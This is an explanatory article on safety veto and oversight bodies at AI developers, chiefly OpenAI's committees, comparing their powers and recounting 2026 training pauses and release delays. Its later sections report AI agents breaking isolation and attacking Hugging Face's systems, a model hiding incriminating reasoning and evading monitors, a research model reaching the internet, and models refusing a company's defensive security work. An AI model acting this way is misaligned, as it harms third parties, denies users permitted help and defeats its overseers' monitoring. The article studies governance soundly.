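# Independent safety veto bodies inside AI developers

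## What is a safety veto inside an AI company, and what might it change?

A safety veto is the power of a person or group inside an AI company to stop work that the company's leaders want to go ahead. Some developers of large AI models have given a version of this power to a committee, an officer or a board. For example, suppose Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wants to release a new model next month. The company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, reads the test results and refuses to approve the release. OpenAI then can't release the model until the committee changes its mind.

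Here, Altman is the proposer, the person who wants to go ahead, and the SSC is a veto body because its refusal stops the work. The effect on that one model is clear, but it is harder to say how the committee's existence affects which models Altman brings forward, his chances of keeping his job, and the outside stakeholders (users and members of the public, who neither run nor own the company).

### Advising, delaying, blocking, requiring changes

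"Oversight" can mean any of four powers, and OpenAI's own committees have held most of them at one time or another.

The power to advise leaves the decision with the company's leaders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that assesses risks and safeguards, has this kind of power. OpenAI (2025) described its task as "making recommendations to leadership". The SSC also began as an adviser. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. Leaders can override advice, but it can still influence a decision because overriding a written warning leaves a record.

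Four months later the committee had a new chair, Kolter, and more power. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it could now, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. How strong this power is depends on who decides whether the concerns have been resolved. If the committee decides, it can effectively block a release by delaying it indefinitely, but if management does, the committee can do little more than give advice and delay the release for a while.

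The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement with OpenAI that preceded the company's restructuring, gives the SSC the power both to block releases and to require changes. The SSC may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee can therefore use its own judgment as well as check whether a model passed its tests. Requiring changes is more flexible than blocking, because the model can still be released, for example with an added filter or to fewer customers. It is also harder for the reviewers, who have to know which change would help.

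Under the same agreement, the SSC is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A project that needs approval, or sign-off, cannot proceed until the committee records a yes. If the committee may only object, the project goes ahead unless the committee acts in time, which is hard for part-time directors when the release schedule is fast.

People close to these bodies blur the distinctions too. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request that leaders may decline is advice, but Kolter was probably speaking loosely, not describing a reduction in the committee's powers, since he also said that the 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

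### Training, internal use, release

A veto can apply before a training run starts, before the company's staff use a finished model, or before customers get it. The second stage, internal deployment, is the least familiar. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At that stage the system is already doing real work, but outsiders can't see it.

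A committee that can only refuse a release cannot stop a company from using the model internally first. Internal versions of a model often run with fewer safeguards than the public version, and companies sometimes use "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request. Internal models can also have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release because a company that uses its best model to design the next one is already shaping what it will later ask permission to release.

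Some models may never be released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use a growing number of their most capable systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems run. They focus on two dangers. A company might hand its AI research to a system that covertly pursues unintended goals, and lose control of that system. Or automated research might help a company accumulate so much power unnoticed that it disrupts democratic institutions. A committee that reviews only releases would learn of either one after it happened, if ever. The paper's proposals include a separate board to oversee internal deployment.

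If the veto comes before training, however, there is no model to test, so the reviewers must judge a plan and a forecast. Internal use is difficult to review for a different reason: staff keep retraining a system and connecting it to others, with no launch date to force a decision. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A company that wants a veto at this stage has to decide what triggers a review, for instance by requiring sign-off each time a system gets new permissions.

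OpenAI's agreement is somewhat ambiguous about how far the SSC's power extends. It explicitly provides the power to halt releases, but the SSC's oversight and approval right also cover safety practices in "model development and deployment".

### Discipline and selection

Economists and political scientists would call the relation between a board and a chief executive a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who knows more about the work and has their own aims. The principal can reward or replace the agent but cannot watch everything the agent does. In a company, the principal is the board, a trust or the shareholders, and the agent is the proposer.

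The principal wants any accountability arrangement to make the current agent behave well, which is discipline, and to help find and keep the right agent, which is selection. Fox and Stephenson (2011), in *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, describe elections as serving both purposes, since voters can "sanction poor performance" and "select good types".

The two can pull apart. Besley and Smart (2005), in *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, studied a government whose leader may be good or bad. A good leader serves the voters; a bad one diverts public money to himself. Voters see total spending but do not know what public services truly cost. In his first term, then, a bad leader can grab as much as possible and lose the election, or take a modest amount, let voters put the high spending down to high costs, and pass for a good leader. As LSE's *Political Agency and Public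 Finance*, a lecture on the model, sets out, imitation pays when

ŝ ≥ (1 − δ)S

where ŝ is the modest amount, S is the most he could take in a term, and δ is the value today of one unit taken next term.

Let S be 10, ŝ be 4 and δ be one half. A bad leader who grabs everything gets 10. If he imitates a good one, he gets 4 now and 10 later, which is worth 5 today, for a total of 9. So he grabs everything, and the voters remove him. Now suppose a constitutional limit lowers the most he can take from 10 to 7. Grabbing gets him 7, while imitating gets him 4 plus half of 7, or 7.5. So he imitates, wins re-election and takes 7 in his second term. This assumes that high costs are at least as common as low ones, so that high spending does not give him away. The limit cuts the first-term loss from 10 to 4, but it also keeps in office a bad leader whom the voters would otherwise have removed.

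Like that limit, a safety veto takes away the worst thing a reckless leader could do. The model concerns taxes and elections, so applying its result to AI companies is an inference. For example, a reckless chief executive who expects the committee to stop his most dangerous launches might propose milder ones. The board might then mistake him for a careful chief executive and keep him in the job. He would still be in charge when a decision came up that the committee has no power over, such as how staff use an unreleased model.

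This tension between discipline and selection does not always arise. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models a leader whose results depend on both effort and quality, neither of which voters can observe. Stronger accountability draws out more effort, and its effect on what voters learn about quality depends on which leaders the extra effort helps most. If leaders must monitor civil servants, extra effort helps weak leaders most, because strong ones already have the civil servants' cooperation. The gap in results narrows and voters learn less about their leader's quality, so discipline conflicts with selection. If the effort goes into designing an ambitious reform that civil servants must then carry out, strong leaders gain most, so the gap widens and voters learn more.

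*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, a 2017 study of US governors, measured the two effects separately and found that both were positive. The possibility of re-election had a significant effect on governors' effort and a weaker effect on who stayed in office. Governors face voters rather than a safety committee, so the finding bears on vetoes only indirectly, but it suggests that the two effects need not have opposite signs in practice.

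### Wrongful release and wrongful block

A reviewer can make two errors: wrongful release, which lets through something that should have been stopped, and wrongful block, which stops something that should have gone ahead. Gratton and Morelli (2021), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, treat the balance between these errors as the central trade-off in political vetoes, because a second decision-maker stops some bad reforms but also some good ones.

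Take an invented case of 100 proposed releases, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe.

| Reviewer | Wrongful releases | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Blocks half of all proposals at random | 5 | 45 |
| Has a test that flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones | 2 | 9 |
| Reads the same test more strictly, flagging 9 dangerous and 27 safe | 1 | 27 |
| Has a better test, flagging 9 dangerous and 9 safe | 1 | 9 |

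A reviewer who knows nothing can halve the number of wrongful releases by blocking models at random, but this also blocks half the safe models. Reading the same test more strictly prevents one more wrongful release and causes 18 more wrongful blocks. Only the better test reduces one error without increasing the other, which is why staff and access to evidence matter as much as formal authority. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, made a similar point to O'Brien when he said his cautious optimism about Kolter's committee depended on whether it could hire staff.

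The four powers also differ in how they affect this trade-off. A block only chooses one side of it. A delay gives reviewers time to run another test and possibly learn more, and a required change may make a dangerous release safe. Either can fail. For example, if a delay produces no new evidence, the company has lost those weeks and learned nothing.

The two errors need not count equally. One wrongful release of a model that helps someone build a weapon could outweigh a great many wrongful blocks. A wrongful block also deprives mainly the company of revenue and its customers of a useful product, while a wrongful release may largely harm people who never dealt with the company. A proposer who thinks mainly of the company will therefore tend to accept more risk of wrongful release than the public would.

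Wrongful blocks are also harder to detect afterwards. In Gratton and Morelli's model, voters may learn whether a reform was good once it is in force, but they never see the results of a vetoed reform. A reviewer who worries about his reputation therefore has a reason to refuse when in doubt. The same seems to apply to a safety committee, because nobody can use the record of an unreleased model to embarrass its members.

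### From governments to companies

The formal models of vetoes describe voters, governments, legislatures and courts, not AI companies, so any application to one is an inference that depends on the following translation.

| In the political models | In an AI company | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Principal: a board, trust or shareholders | The principal is not the public that may suffer the harm |
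| Government or elected leader | Proposer: the chief executive or product leadership | The proposer may also gain money and market position from going ahead |
| Second chamber or court | Veto body | The veto body may be part of the principal |

Comparing a safety committee to a court implies different incentives than comparing it to a second chamber. Fox and Stephenson model a court whose judges need not please voters, and they set aside the possibility that the judges are biased. Gratton and Morelli model a politician who wants to look competent. A safety committee could resemble either one, depending on who appoints its members and whether they hope for reappointment.

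OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into either category. The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, which appoints and can remove the company's directors, so some of the people who hold the veto also belong to the principal. Many of the same people may sit on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, must be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring.

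Another problem is that the public may not know when a release is vetoed. In Gratton and Morelli's model, voters can see whether the veto player passed or refused a proposal. But Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Although the board can know about a refusal, the public can't draw any conclusion about Altman from one that is kept secret.

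The main weakness in applying the political models to an AI company is that the public cannot dismiss its head. In those models, the voters who suffer from a bad decision also help decide whether the leader stays. OpenAI's arrangements partly address this, though they give users and citizens no vote on who runs the company. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit must also notify the Attorney General before it consents to certain changes, such as a change of control.

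It is also uncertain how firmly the nonprofit's board acts as a principal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called its control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did remove Altman in 2023, but only temporarily. If investors decide whether a chief executive stays, and if they reward speed, then the principal pushes for release and the veto body may be the only group pushing against it. In an AI company, a finding that voters gain from a veto therefore applies to whoever can replace the chief executive, and to the public only as far as those people want what the public wants.

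## Who can block a training run or a release at each developer?

At OpenAI, Sam Altman decides whether to release a new model. An internal safety group advises him first, and the board can reverse his decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a second officer made the decision alongside the chief executive. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, and Meta and Microsoft left the decision to senior managers. Developers often revise these rules, so a description may be accurate only for the version it is based on.

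### How a model gets from testing to launch at OpenAI

The main rules are in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

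Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a novel biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model or continuing to develop a Critical one.

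Suppose OpenAI has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The decision to release it would run like this:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. If the tests leave room for doubt, it can recommend a closer study, such as having experts try to misuse the model.
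3. If the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends changes, such as stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
5. Altman, or someone he designates, decides. He can reject the SAG's advice and accept the remaining risk.
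6. The SSC can review his decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

The SAG is an advisory review, and a fairly weak one on paper. OpenAI says it has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a launch by refusing to finish its work, and leaders may decide without it. Altman or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. A member who kept opposing launches would need to be reappointed by the person she had opposed.

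OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has some influence over what Altman is asked to decide. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. A finding that a model is High also creates extra work for OpenAI. Altman could presumably overturn such a finding, since he makes all final decisions, but he would have to do so on the record. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

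The public gets less information. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for a major launch, though it may redact or summarise them. It does not commit to publishing the SAG's recommendation, so if Altman overruled the SAG, outsiders might never learn of it.

This arrangement predates 2025. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the SAG's creation to the first version of the framework, in December 2023. OpenAI described the same division of labour in an earlier safety update, in which the SAG recommends, company leaders decide, and the board oversees.

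The April 2025 version changed the rule that the decision-makers apply. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published two months earlier, summarised the old rule, under which a model's score after safeguards had to be "medium" or lower for release and "high" or lower for further development. OpenAI can now release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It dropped the old method, which re-ran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, because it came to regard this as a flawed way to find out whether each safeguard worked. But the new rule gives Altman more power, because he judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

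### What the board's committee can do

The SSC was much closer to management at first than it is now. OpenAI announced it on 28 May 2024, shortly after starting to train a new model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical leaders also had seats, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company whose plans they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

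The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, which led to a new committee. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the technical leaders were no longer members. Company leaders would brief the new committee on safety tests for major releases, and it would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Without that contact, the committee could block a release only over problems that the leaders proposing it chose to disclose.

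OpenAI's descriptions of the committee's power have varied since then:

- In September 2024, the SSC could delay a release "along with the full board". This could mean that either body could impose a delay, or that the two had to act together. On the second reading, the rest of the board could let a launch go ahead over the committee's objection.
- In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", with no mention of the full board.
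- In April 2025, the Preparedness Framework did not mention delay. Under it the SSC has "visibility" into the process, can review decisions and can demand reports. The power to reverse a decision belongs to the board.

The April framework sets out a routine procedure and does not withdraw the authority that OpenAI had announced seven months earlier. The company's later agreement with the California Attorney General also gives the SSC the power to halt releases. Still, someone who read only the framework would conclude that the committee's role is to monitor and that any action is up to the full board.

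A power to reverse a launch is also weaker than a sign-off because it may be used too late. The framework does not require Altman to wait between approving a launch and carrying it out, so OpenAI could release a model before the directors meet and object. They could then order the company to withdraw it, but people would already have used it. If OpenAI had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could have kept a copy, and the reversal would achieve very little. A sign-off avoids this because the launch can't happen until the committee approves it.

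OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change to a safety rule that blocks a launch they want, unless the board steps in. Under the Preparedness Framework, proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for a recommendation and then through the usual procedure, which ends with the chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI planned for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to approve a single safety framework with defined criteria for launching a model.

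This matters because an existing clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI doesn't assign this decision to a particular body, so Altman presumably has the final say here too.

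### Training and internal use at OpenAI

On paper, OpenAI's procedure also applies before release. The Preparedness Framework covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that only staff will use, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Before staff use a model that reaches High in cybersecurity on a large scale, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI can also review a model during development if its forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk.

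Under the framework's strictest provision, which covers Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a stop rule rather than a veto, because no separate body has to refuse anything. The company's leaders are again the ones who apply it, so it binds only as firmly as they enforce it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is much lower than the first document's, and it covers any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable,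 the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use".

OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and that appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive. OpenAI (2026) also called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one. The 2026 document therefore changes what OpenAI has to assess and write down for decisions in the United States, but the chief executive still makes the final decision.

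For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models there, also exercise "systemic risk oversight". OpenAI does not define this oversight or say whether the directors could keep a model out of Europe. The directors and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight". This is a weaker power than the approval the SSC was to have over the safety framework OpenAI planned in 2024, though the two documents have different purposes.

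The newest account of the procedure, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This is the clearest gate OpenAI has described between training a model and letting staff use it.

The post is vaguer about who can block a model. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under the April 2025 framework, the SAG's job included reviewing every covered deployment. The softer wording could reflect the larger number of decisions, since a research group probably moves many minor models between stages. But it allows staff to move an important model into internal use without taking it to the SAG, and it doesn't give the SSC a vote.

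OpenAI is still writing its rules for training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded for success. The documentation could serve as part of a veto only if someone had the power to reject it. Ideally it would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

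Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The delay matters because on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. The same post covered the safeguards that Critical models require, so OpenAI may well have considered the condition for continuing development satisfied. Under the published procedure, though, Altman had the final say on whether those safeguards were good enough, and the board could reverse his decision.

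### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's main document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its own Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel this policy, but different people read the reports at each company.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025, the reports went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with making the policy work. Together they decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Before going ahead, the two shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

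If the officer's approval was necessary, the officer held a veto over the chief executive, a power that nobody on OpenAI's SAG has. It is less clear what would have happened if they had disagreed. The officer was also an employee, so Amodei might have had other ways to get the answer he wanted. The board and the Trust learned of each decision but did not have to approve it. They could presumably have used their general powers to intervene, up to replacing the chief executive, though replacing him would be a drastic way to stop one launch.

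Amodei and the officer could propose changes to Anthropic's policy, but the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust. This avoided a gap in OpenAI's procedure, which lets the same person approve both a launch and a change to the launch rules. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so the 2025 division of roles may have changed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for California's AI safety statute, alongside its scaling policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it needs to. That reading is harsh, because a company can have good reasons to go beyond its legal duties in a voluntary policy. But a company can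 more easily drop a veto that exists only in the voluntary document.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has also begun a voluntary 14-day wait between building a model and using it for AI research, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A wait gives reviewers time to find a problem, though it doesn't by itself let them act on one. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks, which would put a veto outside the company.

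### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind came closest to requiring a sign-off. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached one of the company's critical capability levels could go into general release only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

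The framework was less precise about which body would decide. It listed several that might review the company's response when a model neared a threshold, including an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. Legg and Ibrahim are senior enough that they could probably stop a launch, but they are also part of the management that wants to launch. Their approval counts as a veto only if the person proposing a release cannot overrule them, and the framework did not specify whether that person could.

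Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, with help from other specialists when needed, and advised a leadership team. The leadership team then decided whether to approve the model, ask for more testing, or require further safeguards. The framework also barred Meta from releasing a model that it rated high-risk and required it to stop developing one that it rated critical. OpenAI's decision process looked similar, except that OpenAI also describes a role for its board.

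xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied more on numbers. For example, the company set a maximum rate at which a model could give dishonest answers on a particular test and still be fit to deploy. It also assigned risks to designated owners within the company. A numerical limit can stop a release without anyone having to stand up to the chief executive, which is a real advantage. The weakness is that somebody chooses the test and the limit, and can change them when a model fails.

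Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025, unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name), the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, read the risk assessment and decided whether development or deployment could continue.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement. In 2023 they described a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. This was unusual because a partner with its own commercial interests could in principle refuse a launch. It is unclear whether the companies ever formally dissolved the board, but it has no role in either of OpenAI's current frameworks, so OpenAI's published procedure does not require its approval.

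### The bodies compared

The table gives the year of any arrangement that may since have changed. "Not specified" means that OpenAI's frameworks leave the point open.

| Body | Power | Decision points covered | Who appoints | Who can overrule | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SAG | Advise | Releases; significant internal agents; some points in development | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Test results and reasons for major launches, but no commitment to publish the SAG's advice |
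| OpenAI: SSC | Delay; under the 2025 agreement, also block and require changes | Releases; oversight of development | The board | Not specified | Its members and remit, but not its refusals |
| OpenAI: full board | Block by reversing a decision; require changes | Any decision under the Preparedness Framework | Not specified | Not specified | No commitment to publish reversals |
| OpenAI: Irish subsidiary's board | "Oversight"; power to block not specified | Models provided in the EU | Not specified | Not specified | Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, within 30 days |
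| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | Approve, jointly with the chief executive | Training and deployment | Unclear | Unclear if the two disagree | Summaries of the reports on deployed models |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025) | Advise on policy changes; receives decisions before they take effect | Training and deployment | Existing trustees | Chief executive and officer, on a single decision | Nothing specific to its advice |
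| Google DeepMind: governance councils (2025) | Approve safety cases | General release; some internal use | Unclear | Unclear | Safety results for major models |
| Meta: leadership team (2025) | Approve; require changes | Development and release | Company management | Unclear | Safety results for major models |
| xAI: risk owners (2025) | Unclear | Deployment | Company management | Unclear | The test limits |
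| Microsoft: governance executives (2025) | Approve | Development and deployment | Company management | Unclear | Safety information on its own frontier models |

### Which of them hold a veto?

A veto in the strict sense requires someone other than the proposer whose refusal stops the work. OpenAI's full board has such a veto because it can reverse Altman's decision. The SSC has one too, but mainly because of the 2025 agreement. Without that agreement, it would have only the power to delay releases. OpenAI announced that power in September 2024, but neither of the company's frameworks mentions it, and the SSC may share it with the rest of the board.

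Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably held a veto in 2025, because the officer had to make decisions jointly with one other person, which most naturally means that both had to agree. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind's councils held one. A release required their approval, but their leaders came from management, and the framework did not rule out an appeal to someone more senior.

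The SAG and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are advisory on individual decisions, though the Trust also has power through the directors it elects. At Meta and Microsoft, company leaders had the final say, so a refusal would mean the company had changed its mind about its own proposal. xAI's framework gave its risk owners responsibilities but no clear power to block a training run or release.

Existing vetoes are stronger over releases than over training runs. Anthropic's officer had authority to approve training decisions in 2025 but worked for the company. OpenAI's directors hold the veto there, but neither framework requires them to approve a training run before it starts.

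## What have these bodies stopped so far?

OpenAI's SSC provides the clearest case of a safety body holding up an AI company's plans. It requested two delays some time before May 2026, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models they affected. The company stopped much more work later in 2026, when it paused training twice, held back its largest training run for longer, delayed one model and shelved another. OpenAI describes these as its own decisions and hasn't named a safety body that forced any of them on its leaders.

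### The two delays the SSC asked for

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release. Six months later, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he testified in court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and that many other times it had held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates who criticised OpenAI's restructuring.

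Management seems to have agreed to both requests. If so, neither tested whether the committee could block a launch that Altman insisted on. It should be able to, since OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General lets it halt a release, but by Kolter's account it has never had to use that power.

A committee's requests for data may matter more than its formal refusals. For example, suppose a committee reviewing a model asks for another test of whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The test delays the launch by two weeks, but a count of the committee's refusals would not include that delay.

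### The Hugging Face incident and the first training pause

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which OpenAI let some staff use. By July 2026, OpenAI had paused access because the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's training and adding monitoring.

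The more serious failure came that same month, when AI agents taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

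OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. In hindsight, continuing the tests was a wrongful release because OpenAI should have stopped them, even though no customer had access to the models. It is unclear whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings. The committee has since been overseeing OpenAI's investigation, but a veto over releases could not have prevented the attack.

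After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra, its next flagship model. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for how models behave. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger reinforcement learning runs. It restarted the large frontier run on 28 August, but some small experimental runs were still on hold in early September. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

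OpenAI also set a rule for stopping work during an incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams had another 30 minutes to show it was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is the reverse of what happened on 27 June. It also depends on monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

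### Astra's delay and limited release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowing the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

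On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests and from expert-led assessments. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. In one test of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

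OpenAI released Astra two days later, just under four weeks after the August announcement. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the training pause and partly because OpenAI took extra time on safety.

OpenAI also held back Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get them at first, including organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI planned to add more defenders later. This resembles a required change more than a block, because customers still got the model.

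OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, but it expected its safeguards to stop some legitimate work. Hugging Face had already run into this problem with Anthropic's models, which refused to help it against the July attack. It turned to an open-source Chinese model instead.

Astra was also worse than its predecessor in one respect that matters for safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI judged the model better behaved overall and released it anyway. That may have been right, but independent reviewers exist to check such judgements. In its posts of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI attributes its decisions to "we" and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC.

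The overview also mentions a new "blocking" evaluation of a model's behaviour before staff may use it. Staff should therefore be unable to use a model that fails, though OpenAI doesn't say who judges the result or who could make an exception.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring caught the incident this time, and The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported that a second AI model, which monitors the one in training, had detected it. In July, OpenAI had not been running its monitors of models' reasoning on the tests that led to the break-in.

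The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference", according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Inference means running a model to get output, so the pause had also affected the company's own use of its models.

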